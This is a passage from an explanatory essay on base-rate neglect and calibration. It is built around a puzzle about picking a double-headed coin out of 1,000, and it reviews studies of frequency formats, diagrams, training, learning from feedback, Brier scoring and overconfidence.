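Sirota and colleagues argue that if people are naturally suited to counts, they should process them easily, whereas working out how groups fit together takes deliberate analysis. The link between cognitive ability and success with counts therefore seems to favour the nested-sets account. Brase, who supports the ecological account, replies that able people may just be better at turning a written problem into a form that suits the mind.

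Girotto and Gonzalez tried to separate the two accounts by describing a single patient in whole-number "chances", such as so many chances out of ten of having a symptom. People did well, which suggested that clear subsets were enough. But Brase and Hill, who take the ecological side, object that ten chances are hard to distinguish from ten cases. Brase later gave people problems worded this way and asked how they had thought about the numbers. Those who had taken the chances as frequencies did better than those who had taken them as probabilities, though the text was the same. This is suggestive, but people chose their own interpretation, and better solvers may be more likely to think of counts.

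Research on pictures is just as divided. An icon array has one small symbol for each case, so people can count the cases. The circles of a Venn diagram show how groups overlap but contain nothing to count. Brase found that icon arrays helped much more than circles, and that circles with dots inside came in between, as the ecological account predicts. Sirota and colleagues found no benefit from making the icons more realistic. In their second study, the data were about 13 times as probable if realism made no difference as if it did. This is good evidence that realism doesn't help, but weaker evidence against the ecological account, because people can count plain symbols as easily as realistic ones.

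In the meta-analysis, visual aids helped about as much as counts. Adding a visual aid to a problem stated in probabilities raised the average success rate from 4% to 26%, compared with 24% for counts alone. With both counts and a visual aid, the average was 47%. According to Fenwick and colleagues, Ottley and others also raised accuracy from about 5% to over 40% just by rewriting the text.

The two accounts now overlap a good deal. Both sides accept that counts work when they preserve the groups within groups, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage say that their 1995 paper already included this idea. Brase and Hill complain that other researchers have since reinvented it at least four times under new names. The two sides still disagree about whether counts have an extra advantage because of how the mind evolved. This disagreement hardly matters for the coin puzzle, because the table of draws uses counts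 and also makes the groups clear.

### When the question mentions only one coin

Even when given counts, people can answer wrongly if the question leaves out one of the hypotheses. Bordalo and colleagues rewrote their urn problem so that, of every 100 balls, 20 were green and in urn A, 15 were green and in urn B, and the other 65 were blue. A green ball therefore has a 20 in 35 chance, or 57%, of coming from urn A.

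When the question named both urns, far more people answered correctly than in the probability version. When it asked only about urn A, the most common answer was 20%. These people had found the right 20 balls but compared them with all 100 instead of the 35 green ones. They didn't have to multiply anything, as they would have in the probability version, but they still left out urn B.

Talboy and Schneider similarly found that, in other problems, almost everyone who answered incorrectly had used a number straight from the text, such as the size of the whole population. People did better when the question repeated which group to compare with.

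In the coin puzzle, the corresponding mistake is to compare the 1,024 double-headed draws with all 1,024,000, which gives 0.1%. It would be better to ask how many of the draws that show ten heads are of the double-headed coin and how many are of a fair one.

### Diagrams

A double tree splits the population by hypothesis, then by evidence, and then combines the cases with the same evidence. For the coins, the 1,024 double-headed draws and the 999 fair ones would share a single box of 2,023. An ordinary tree leaves them on separate branches, so the solver has to realise that they belong together.

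Kunzelmann and colleagues tested double trees on advanced medical students, who solved 80% of problems with counts and 73% with probabilities. These rates are very high, but the diagrams already contained all the necessary numbers, so the students only had to find the right ones. The students also knew more about diagnostic tests than most participants do.

Diagrams don't always help. In a study by Khan and colleagues, only about 20% of participants solved the breast cancer problem, and visual aids made no significant difference, although 89% of participants said they had used them. Some found the pictures confusing and went back to the text. But Cui and colleagues report another study in which most of the fourth-grade children solved such problems with icon arrays, so the difficulty can't lie entirely in the reasoning. People may also benefit from handling the cases themselves. Vallée-Tourangeau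 and colleagues gave participants a pack of cards representing the cases. Those who could manipulate the cards more scored 0.77 on average, while those who could manipulate them less scored 0.52.

A full tree for ten tosses would be unmanageable, with 1,024 possible sequences for each kind of coin and 2,048 endings in all. Hoffrage and colleagues, who recommend trees of counts, admit that the trees grow this quickly as evidence is added. The coin puzzle doesn't require the full tree because only two endings matter, all heads from each kind of coin.

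### How long training lasts

Instruction raises success rates much more than changing the format does, at least at first. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught one group to put probabilities into Bayes' formula and others to translate them into grids or trees of counts. Hardly anyone could solve the problems before the training. Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage made the same comparison in a one-hour class for medical students. Sirota and colleagues instead taught everyone with diagrams and varied whether the wording used counts or chances.

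| Study | What people learned | Correct soon after | Correct later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer | Counts | 75–90% | Still high after 5 weeks |
| Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer | Bayes' formula | About 60% | About 20% after 5 weeks |
| Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage | Counts | – | 47% after 2 months |
| Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage | Bayes' formula | – | 16% after 2 months |
| Sirota and colleagues | Diagrams, with counts or chances | 64–74% | About 55% after 1 week |

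People forgot the formula faster than the counts, but they may still be able to retain a formula. When Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer offered a reward, people who had learned the formula still got about 70% correct on the later test, and some said in interviews that they had practised. In a South Korean study by Kim and colleagues, medical students got about 86% correct after either kind of lesson.

Sirota and colleagues' results also bear on the dispute about why counts work. The two wordings were about equally effective, and the data were five times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one. The researchers concluded that students had learned how the groups fit together, not just how to turn probabilities into counts.

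Much shorter lessons can help too, though less. About 70% of people who took Talboy and Schneider's tutorial, which lasted under ten minutes, gave at least one correct answer, compared with just under 55% of people who didn't take it. All the problems used counts, so the untrained group did much better than untrained groups in the other studies.

### Two hundred rounds of feedback

People might also learn from experience, without a lesson, if they could see how often their answers were right. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested this with the numbers from the cab problem. Of 100 projects, 15 were successes and 85 were failures. A computer picked one at random and ran a test that gave the right result 80% of the time. Participants stated the chance that the project was a success if the test was positive, and the chance if it was negative. The correct answers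 are 41% and 4%.

The 128 participants were undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Half of them knew the 15% and the 80%. The other half knew only that some projects were successes and that the test was imperfect, so at first they could only guess. Both groups then went through 200 rounds, each with a new random project. They saw the test result and the true outcome after every round, and a record of all earlier rounds stayed on the screen. They gave new answers in each of the first 100 rounds and every tenth round after that. Accurate answers improved their chance of winning $25.

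In the first round, 56% of those who knew the numbers answered 80% for a positive test and 20% for a negative one, which ignores the base rate completely. Only 5% were right. The group's answers then improved slowly, and less than those of the people who had started without the numbers.

| Average answer | Round 1 | Round 100 | Round 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test, knew the numbers | 64% | 53% | 54% |
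| Positive test, did not know them | 60% | 47% | 46% |
| Negative test, knew the numbers | 22% | 16% | – |
| Negative test, did not know them | 39% | 11% | – |

After 200 rounds, people who knew the numbers still thought, on average, that a project with a positive test was more likely to succeed than fail. By then they had seen about 59 positive tests, and roughly six in ten of those projects had failed. About 13% of the group gave the 80% and 20% answers in both the first and last rounds.

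The difference in final accuracy came from people who saw the numbers and initially ignored the base rate. Their final answers for a positive test were about 15 points higher than those of the group without the numbers. People who saw the numbers but started with some other answer ended up about as accurate as that group.

These people could learn. Esponda and colleagues ran the experiment again with one change, which was to tell participants after the first round if their answers were wrong. They didn't give the right answers or explain the mistakes. The average answer for a positive test fell to 43% by the last round, and people who had completely ignored the base rate learned about as well as the rest.

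In another version, participants could lock in their answers at any point and stop revising them, although this didn't let them leave early. Only half of those who knew the numbers chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those who didn't. Some who locked in early may have had good reason, since people who understood the numbers needed less feedback. But many who had ignored the base rate, and so needed the feedback, also stopped early.

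Summarising the feedback helped both groups. The researchers gave people a running table of how often each combination had occurred and the share of positive tests that had come from successes, so they didn't have to search through the record. The average answer for a positive test fell to 44% among people who knew the numbers and 41% among those who didn't. Even then, 8% of the people who knew the numbers gave the 80% and 20% answers at both the start and the end.

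To separate stubbornness from inattention, Esponda and colleagues used a simple model:

later answer = (η × first answer + σn × observed frequency) ÷ (η + σn)

Here n is the number of relevant outcomes, η is the number of outcomes that the first answer counts for, and σ is the fraction of outcomes that the person takes in. For positive tests, the estimated η was 4.2 and σ was 0.10 among people who knew the numbers, compared with 2.2 and 0.18 among those who didn't. So the first group learned about as much from 59 positive tests as a fully attentive person would from six, and the second group about as much as from eleven. If people who saw the running table paid full attention to it, as these estimates assume, stubbornness and inattention were about equally important.

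Learning the right answer to one problem only partly taught people to use base rates. At the end, both groups were told the numbers in a new problem, in which 95% of projects were successes and the test was 85% accurate. The chance of success was therefore 99% after a positive test and 77% after a negative one. Among people who had known the numbers in the first problem, 25% roughly ignored the new base rate, compared with 47% of the others. But their average answers were still only 85% after a positive test and 41% after a negative one.

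The same thing happened in a voting problem with 130 people in each condition. One option always paid $6. The other looked like a gamble, but because of how a computer voted, choosing it always paid either $6 or $10. After 99 rounds, 57% of people who had the full details chose the better option, compared with 75% of those who didn't. When the researchers made the description more complicated, the figures were 70% with the full details and 73% without. People apparently paid more attention to feedback when the problem no longer looked easy.

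This suggests telling someone who answers "99.9%" that the answer is wrong before showing them any evidence. It doesn't suggest hiding the numbers in the coin puzzle, because the solver needs them to calculate the answer. Learning from real coin flips would be very slow. Ten heads turn up only once in about 506 attempts, so a person would need almost 30,000 attempts to see as many relevant cases as Esponda and colleagues' participants saw in 200 rounds. A computer could simulate these attempts in moments and show only the runs of ten heads, with the kind of coin that produced each one.

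Showing the coin and the run together would be important. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel's *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning* describes an earlier experiment by Christensen-Szalanski and Beach in which people used the base rate after seeing cases along with their evidence. People did not use it successfully when they had seen only how common each kind of case was and had read separately how reliable the evidence was. Seeing only how often fair coins come out of a bag might therefore do little good.

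### Doubling the odds

For coins, the odds form of Bayes' rule gives a procedure short enough to do without a diagram:

1. Write down the number of double-headed coins and the number of fair coins, here 1 : 999.
2. Double the first number once for each head, which after ten heads gives 1,024 : 999.
3. Divide the first number by the sum of the two, which gives 1,024/2,023, or 50.6%.

If one of 200 coins is double-headed and a coin picked at random lands heads six times in a row, the odds that it is the double-headed one go from 1 : 199 to 64 : 199, which is a probability of 64/263, or 24%. If two of the 1,000 coins were double-headed, the starting odds would be 2 : 998, and ten heads in a row would raise the probability of having picked a double-headed coin to 67%.

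The final odds are the same two numbers as in the last row of the table of draws. In the table, the number for double-headed coins stays at 1,024 and the number for fair coins halves, while in the procedure the fair number stays at 999 and the double-headed number doubles. Writing down both numbers also makes it harder to forget the fair coins. The most likely mistake is in the last step, where someone might read odds of 1 : 3 as a probability of one third instead of one quarter.

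Starns and colleagues came close to testing this method in 2019, using medical-style problems instead of coins. They taught people to draw one bar for each hypothesis, with its length showing the prior, and to fill in the fraction given by the likelihood. Comparing the filled parts gives the posterior odds, and participants answered in odds, such as "1.5 times more likely". The trained participants improved substantially while control groups did not, and they kept some of the benefit without bars to look at. In some cases they did as well as people who had learned Bayes' theorem. But the lesson combined bars with odds, so the improvement can't be credited to the odds alone.

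The bars would also be hard to use for the coin puzzle, and Starns and colleagues acknowledge that they work less well with extreme probabilities. If the bar for the double-headed coin were a millimetre long, the bar for the fair coins would be almost a metre long, with slightly less than a millimetre filled in. Doubling the odds avoids this difficulty, but students still have to memorise the rule. Most of Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's unpaid participants could no longer use their formula after five weeks. A teacher might do better to start with the table of draws, so that a student who forgets whether to double or halve can work it out again.

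## Whether confidence matches accuracy

A solver who is 99.9% sure that the coin is rigged whenever ten heads come up is badly calibrated. In 1,000 such cases, about 494 of the coins will be fair, but 99.9% confidence implies only one.

Psychologists check stated probabilities in much the same way, though they usually ask many different questions instead of repeating one. They group the answers by stated probability and work out what fraction of each group was right. Plotting these fractions against the stated probabilities gives a calibration curve. For a perfectly calibrated person the curve is a straight diagonal line, because 60% of the answers given a probability of 60% are right, and likewise for every other probability.

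A run of ten heads from one bag gives one point on the curve, and runs of other lengths give more. A solver who gives both the bag and the tosses half their proper weight says 15% after five heads, when 3% of such coins are double-headed, and 85% after fifteen, when 97% are. This solver's curve crosses the diagonal in the middle, running below it on the left and above it on the right. A solver who looks only at the heads says 97% or more for all these runs, so the points lie near the right-hand edge of the graph, although the true frequencies range from 3% to 97%.

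### Scoring the answers

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. If someone always gives the same probability q for an event that happens a fraction p of the time, then

Brier score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

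The term p(1 − p) depends only on the event, while (q − p)² is a penalty for poor calibration. Among the ten-head cases p is 0.506, which gives these scores:

| Answer after ten heads | p(1 − p) | Calibration penalty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.6% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 99.9% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.51 |

No fixed answer can score better than 0.25 here, because the ten tosses leave that much uncertainty about the coin. A person who says 50% without thinking also scores 0.25. The other two answers do very badly by normal standards. *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments* (Baranski and Petrusic, 1994) notes that calibration penalties above 0.10 are rare. The comparison is a little unfair, since most studies average over many questions, while this calculation uses the same awkward question every time.

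When a person gives different probabilities in different cases, resolution matters too. Resolution is how far the answers separate the cases in which the event happens from those in which it doesn't. In the standard formula, which Baranski and Petrusic set out,

Brier score = calibration penalty + outcome variance − resolution

The outcome variance is p(1 − p), where p is now the overall frequency of the event. The resolution is the squared gap between the event's frequency in each group of identical answers and its overall frequency, averaged over all the cases.

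Among the ten-head cases, anyone who always gives the same answer has a resolution of zero. To see a difference, we have to count every draw from the bag, including those that produce a tail. Only one in 1,000 of these draws is the double-headed coin, so the numbers are tiny and the table gives them in thousandths. The outcome variance is 0.999 thousandths.

| What the person says | Calibration penalty | Resolution | Brier score |
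|---|---|---|---|
| 50.6% after ten heads, 0% after any tail | 0 | 0.505 | 0.494 |
| 99.9% after ten heads, 0% after any tail | 0.480 | 0.505 | 0.974 |
| 0.1% whatever happens | 0 | 0 | 0.999 |

Someone who always says 0.1% is perfectly calibrated, because on average one draw in 1,000 is of the double-headed coin. The answer is far too low after ten heads and slightly too high after any tail, and these errors cancel. But because the answer never changes, it doesn't help distinguish the double-headed coin from a fair one.

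The solver who answers "99.9%" after ten heads and the one who always answers "0.1%" have almost the same Brier score, but the first solver's error is much easier to repair. That solver separates the coins as well as ten tosses allow, and only attaches the wrong number to "ten heads". A friend who knew the solver's record could read every "99.9%" as "51%" and have the best forecast available. The constant "0.1%" can't be improved this way, because it is the same for every coin.

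### Being sure of the coin and being sure of the answer

A solver who calculates a 1,024/2,023 chance, or about 51%, that the coin is double-headed has almost no idea which coin it is, but may be 95% sure that the calculation is correct. The 95% is a judgment about the solver's own reasoning, so checking it would take many puzzles, whereas the 51% posterior could be checked with many coins.

A base-rate puzzle involves both the probability a person gives as the answer and their confidence in the method they used to get it. In a general-knowledge question, a single number expresses both, as when someone says with 80% confidence that Phoenix is bigger than Denver. In a base-rate puzzle, the two can be very different. Someone who answers 99.9% but says they are only 20% sure of their method has the posterior badly wrong, but has a decent sense of their own limits.

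Enke and Graeber (2023) measured both confidence and accuracy in *Cognitive Uncertainty*. In their main experiment on beliefs, 500 people recruited online each solved six problems about two bags, each containing 100 red and blue balls. Bag A held 65, 75 or 90 red balls, and bag B held the same number of blue ones. A computer picked one of the bags, with a stated chance of between 1% and 99% of picking bag A, and then showed one, three or five balls from it. Participants then estimated the probability that the computer had picked bag A.

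On the next screen, participants said how certain they were that the best possible answer lay within one percentage point of their own. The researchers had explained that this answer follows from Bayes' rule and uses only information the participants had. Enke and Graeber call a person's remaining doubt "cognitive uncertainty".

Participants were paid using the Brier score. Their chance of winning $10 was 1 minus the squared error of their answer, so they did best by stating the probability they actually believed. If the same rule applied to the ten-head cases, someone who answered 50.6% would win about 75% of the time, and someone who answered 99.9% would win about 51% of the time.

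People expressed some doubt about more than 90% of their answers. The less certain they were, the closer their answers were to 50%, and the less weight they gave to both the base rate and the balls. The most certain quarter responded most to the true probabilities, the next quarter less, and so on. An earlier experiment with 700 people, which measured doubt with a slider instead, gave similar results. People's doubts were also fairly consistent, with a correlation of about 0.7 between different problems of the same kind.

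A correlation between doubt and answers near the middle doesn't show what causes either, so Enke and Graeber made some of the problems harder by writing numbers such as the base rate as algebraic expressions or by adding another random stage. People became less certain, and their answers moved closer to the middle. The weights people give to the prior and the evidence therefore can't be fixed traits, since the same person will give both less weight when the calculation looks harder. The coin puzzle makes solvers work out a fair coin's chance of ten heads themselves, which might well have the same effect.

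Enke and Graeber explain the pattern with a model in which people start from a default answer and move only part of the way towards the correct one:

average answer = λ × correct answer + (1 − λ) × default

The weight λ falls as a person's thinking gets noisier. With a default of 50% and a λ of one half, the average answer would be 27% after five heads, 50% after ten and 74% after fifteen. The correct answers are 3%, 51% and 97%.

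In the standard puzzle, then, doubt doesn't make answers less accurate on average, because the default of 50% is already correct. Doubt can even help someone who commits the inverse fallacy. The model assumes that people's calculations are noisy but centred on the correct answer, which isn't true of this person. If they felt unsure and went halfway back to 50%, their answer would fall from 99.9% to about 75%, which is closer to correct even though their reasoning is still wrong.

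The same average could also come from people who sometimes calculate and sometimes answer at random. Enke and Graeber accept either explanation, and say they can't identify the source of the doubt from their question.

The default may not always be 50%. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, argues that it depends on how researchers ask the question, and finds that an uninformative default shifts the beliefs people report even when they have an incentive to be accurate. A solver typing a percentage might default to a different answer from one choosing between "fair", "rigged" and "equally likely".

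Asking people for a probability and how sure they are of it would still help to interpret an answer of 50% to the coin puzzle. Someone who says "50%, and I'm 10% sure" is probably guessing, and someone who says "50.6%, and I'm 95% sure" has probably done the sum. But certainty alone is weak evidence that an answer is right. In the feedback experiment by Esponda and colleagues, many people who had ignored the base rate felt sure enough to lock in their answers early.

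### Overconfidence and the hard–easy effect

Most research on calibration uses factual questions with two possible answers. People choose an answer and state their confidence in it, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%. The best-known finding from this research, which Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed in 1982, is that people's average confidence often exceeds the share of answers they get right.

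People look most overconfident on hard questions, and they tend to be underconfident when they get more than about 80% right. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect.

Some researchers had thought that people were overconfident only about intellectual questions, because they often seemed underconfident about what they saw. Baranski and Petrusic tested this by having ten graduate students compare the distances of two lines from a central marker, over five 90-minute sessions. In the hardest comparisons one distance was about 3% longer than the other, and in the easiest about 10%. The students were overconfident about the hard comparisons and underconfident about the easy ones, so difficulty seems to matter more than subject. Poor knowledge of geography or history can't explain these results, because the task didn't require any.

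When Baranski and Petrusic told people after every trial of a difficult task whether they had been right, their resolution improved but their calibration didn't. They got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but their stated confidence matched their accuracy no better than before. The Brier score alone might not have shown this difference.

In Dorst's *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), about 200 Americans each compared 20 pairs of large US cities and said which city in each pair had more people. Dorst then classed questions as easy if more than 75% of the answers were correct, and the rest as hard.

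| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| Hard | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |

On the hard questions, people were right less than half the time. Guessing would have given them about 50%, so something must have misled them. They may have judged population by fame. San Jose has more people than Seattle, but many Americans probably hear more about Seattle.

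### Can a rational person be miscalibrated?

Dorst questions whether people who are badly calibrated are therefore irrational, but doesn't dispute the findings. A calibration study measures how confident people are and how often they are right. Calling them irrationally overconfident also requires knowing how confident they should have been, given their evidence. None of the studies Dorst cites treats this as a separate quantity.

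In one of Dorst's examples, an urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones, and someone is about to draw one and toss it ten times. Before the draw, the rational confidence in heads is 60% for every toss. But the coin will land heads either every time or never, so a rational person is certain to be miscalibrated. Similarly, after ten heads in the standard puzzle, the right probability of heads is 75% for each of the next ten tosses, but the coin will land heads all ten times if it is double-headed and typically about five times if it is fair.

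Those examples work because the tosses of one coin all depend on whether that coin is rigged. Luck can have the same effect when the cases are independent. Suppose a solver sees ten coins that have each landed heads ten times in a row, and correctly gives each a 50.6% chance of being double-headed. About 6% of the time, eight or more of the coins will turn out to be double-headed, and the solver will look underconfident despite having judged every coin correctly.

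Dorst accepts that calibration can be useful evidence. If observers know nothing relevant that the person didn't know, they should expect opinions that deserve 80% confidence to come true about 80% of the time, so a large shortfall is a sign of overconfidence. But researchers learn how many questions participants got right overall, which the participants didn't know when they answered. A low score suggests that some reasonable answers were wrong through bad luck, which nobody could have allowed for in advance.

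Dorst (2021), an earlier draft of the same paper, gives a numerical example of this. Suppose a person is 80% sure of each of 50 answers. A researcher initially thinks the average confidence justified by the person's evidence is equally likely to be anything from 60% to 99%. The chance that it was below 75%, which would make the person substantially overconfident, is then 37.5%. If only 35 of the 50 answers prove right, that chance rises to 78%.

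Suppose the researcher also knows that the person did badly on the whole test, and so expects every group of answers to have been correct ten percentage points less often than the evidence warranted. The same 35 correct answers then lower the chance of substantial overconfidence to 22%. The ten points are assumed for the example, but they show how much the conclusion depends on what the researcher expects of a rational person.

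To find out how large such effects might be, Dorst simulated a perfect reasoner guessing how biased coins would land. The reasoner knew each coin's chance of heads, which ranged from 50% to 100%, so it always guessed heads and gave that chance as its confidence. It was perfectly calibrated over all the simulated tests. But its average confidence was 72.7% in tests where only 60% of its guesses were right, and 77% in tests where 90% were right. Sorting the tests by their results therefore produces the hard–easy effect even for a perfect reasoner.

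The real participants showed the effect much more strongly than the perfect reasoner. Their calibration curves were flatter, so on this model they fell short of full rationality, though by less than comparing them with the diagonal would suggest. Adding random errors to the reasoner's confidence brought the curves closer together, but the errors had to be large, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Bad luck was also an unlikely explanation for the scores. The participants got 45.2% of the hard questions right, while only 183 of 8 million simulated tests had 51.5% or fewer correct answers.

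Dorst got a better fit by supposing that a person's evidence on one subject can be misleading as a whole, so that their errors on that subject are correlated. That is plausible for city sizes, but Dorst thought of applying it only after seeing the results. The simulations are good evidence that the hard–easy effect doesn't prove irrationality, but much weaker evidence that these particular people were rational.

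Published replies to Dorst are hard to find, but in 1996 Kahneman and Tversky answered a related argument by Gigerenzer. They insisted that probability judgments should be calibrated, and described the disagreement as one about standards, not facts. Dorst's urn is a counterexample if calibration is required of every set of judgments. The requirement is more reasonable for a large and varied set, and Dorst agrees that poor calibration is a good guide to doing better next time. Dorst also concedes the objection that someone whose confidence strays randomly from the rational level isn't fully rational either, and leaves open how the argument would be affected if two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

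Some researchers see better evidence of overconfidence in questions that ask for a range, such as one that a person is 80% sure contains the length of the Amazon. People's ranges are usually much too narrow. In a study that Dorst and Mandelkern discuss, the 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave a range directly, and 57% of the time when they gave its two ends separately. People were overconfident with both methods, but the 18-point difference between them makes it hard to say how overconfident people are.

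None of this rescues the answer 99.9% in the coin puzzle. The puzzle supplies the quantity that calibration studies lack, since anyone can calculate that the evidence justifies 50.6%. Dorst's argument is more relevant to how sure people are of having solved it. Someone whose quick answers usually turn out right has some reason to trust the next one, and people pass this puzzle around precisely because quick answers to it turn out wrong. (Then again, a simple-looking question in a job interview ought to arouse some suspicion.)

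### From trivia and forecasts to base rates

No one appears to have tested whether people who are well calibrated about facts or world events also do better on base-rate puzzles. Either answer is plausible.

The coin puzzle requires people to start from how often similar events have happened and then adjust for the details of the case. Good forecasters often do this, but a person can be well calibrated without it. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited people to forecast world events, gave its forecasters 35 true-or-false statements about politics and economics and scored the calibration and resolution of their confidence. They got 76% right on average. A forecaster who got 76% right and claimed 76% confidence in every answer would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing sound answers from doubtful ones. The test also required knowledge of facts such as Norway's oil production,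 not the ability to combine a prior with evidence.

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2016), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied the calibration of forecasts. Forecasting is closer to base-rate problems than trivia is, but forecasters may be well calibrated because they know politics or are cautious about giving extreme probabilities. The competition also included training in probability, so if its best forecasters turned out to be good at coin puzzles, it would be hard to tell whether their calibration or the training was the reason.

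In a 2012 survey, readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, guessed the year Thomas Bayes was born and gave the probability that they were within 20 years of it. Of those who were about 50% sure, only 17% were right. Yet on a classic problem about sample size, 84% of respondents correctly answered that a small hospital will have more days than a large one on which over 60% of the babies are girls. Only 22% of the participants in Tversky and Kahneman's original study chose that answer. The survey results look at first like evidence that judging one's own accuracy and solving probability problems are separate skills.

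The comments under *2012 survey results* explain why the Bayes question is weak evidence of whether confidence matches accuracy. People will seem overconfident on a question that is harder than it looks and underconfident on one that is easier than it looks, and only a pool of questions can average this out. The Bayes question also had an obvious trap, because Bayes was born around 1701 but his famous essay came out after his death, when he would have been 62. One commenter worked from the essay's date and assumed an author in his thirties, and the guesses as a whole were much too late. A single misleading clue can make a whole community look overconfident, much as Dorst supposes with the cities.

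Another commenter objected to calling anyone "well calibrated" without naming a topic, since a person's calibration may vary by topic. The hospital problem doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns sample size rather than base rates, and many readers of such a forum had probably seen it before.

A proper test would give the same people many factual questions and a set of coin puzzles whose correct answers are well away from 50%. For each puzzle, participants would state the probability that the coin is double-headed and how sure they were that they had worked it out correctly.

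If good calibration on trivia carries over to rigged-coin problems at all, it may well affect only how sure people are of their answers. People learn from trivia how often they are wrong, but not how to weigh 999 fair coins against ten heads. A well-calibrated quiz player might therefore still answer 99.9%, but be less willing than others to bet on it.
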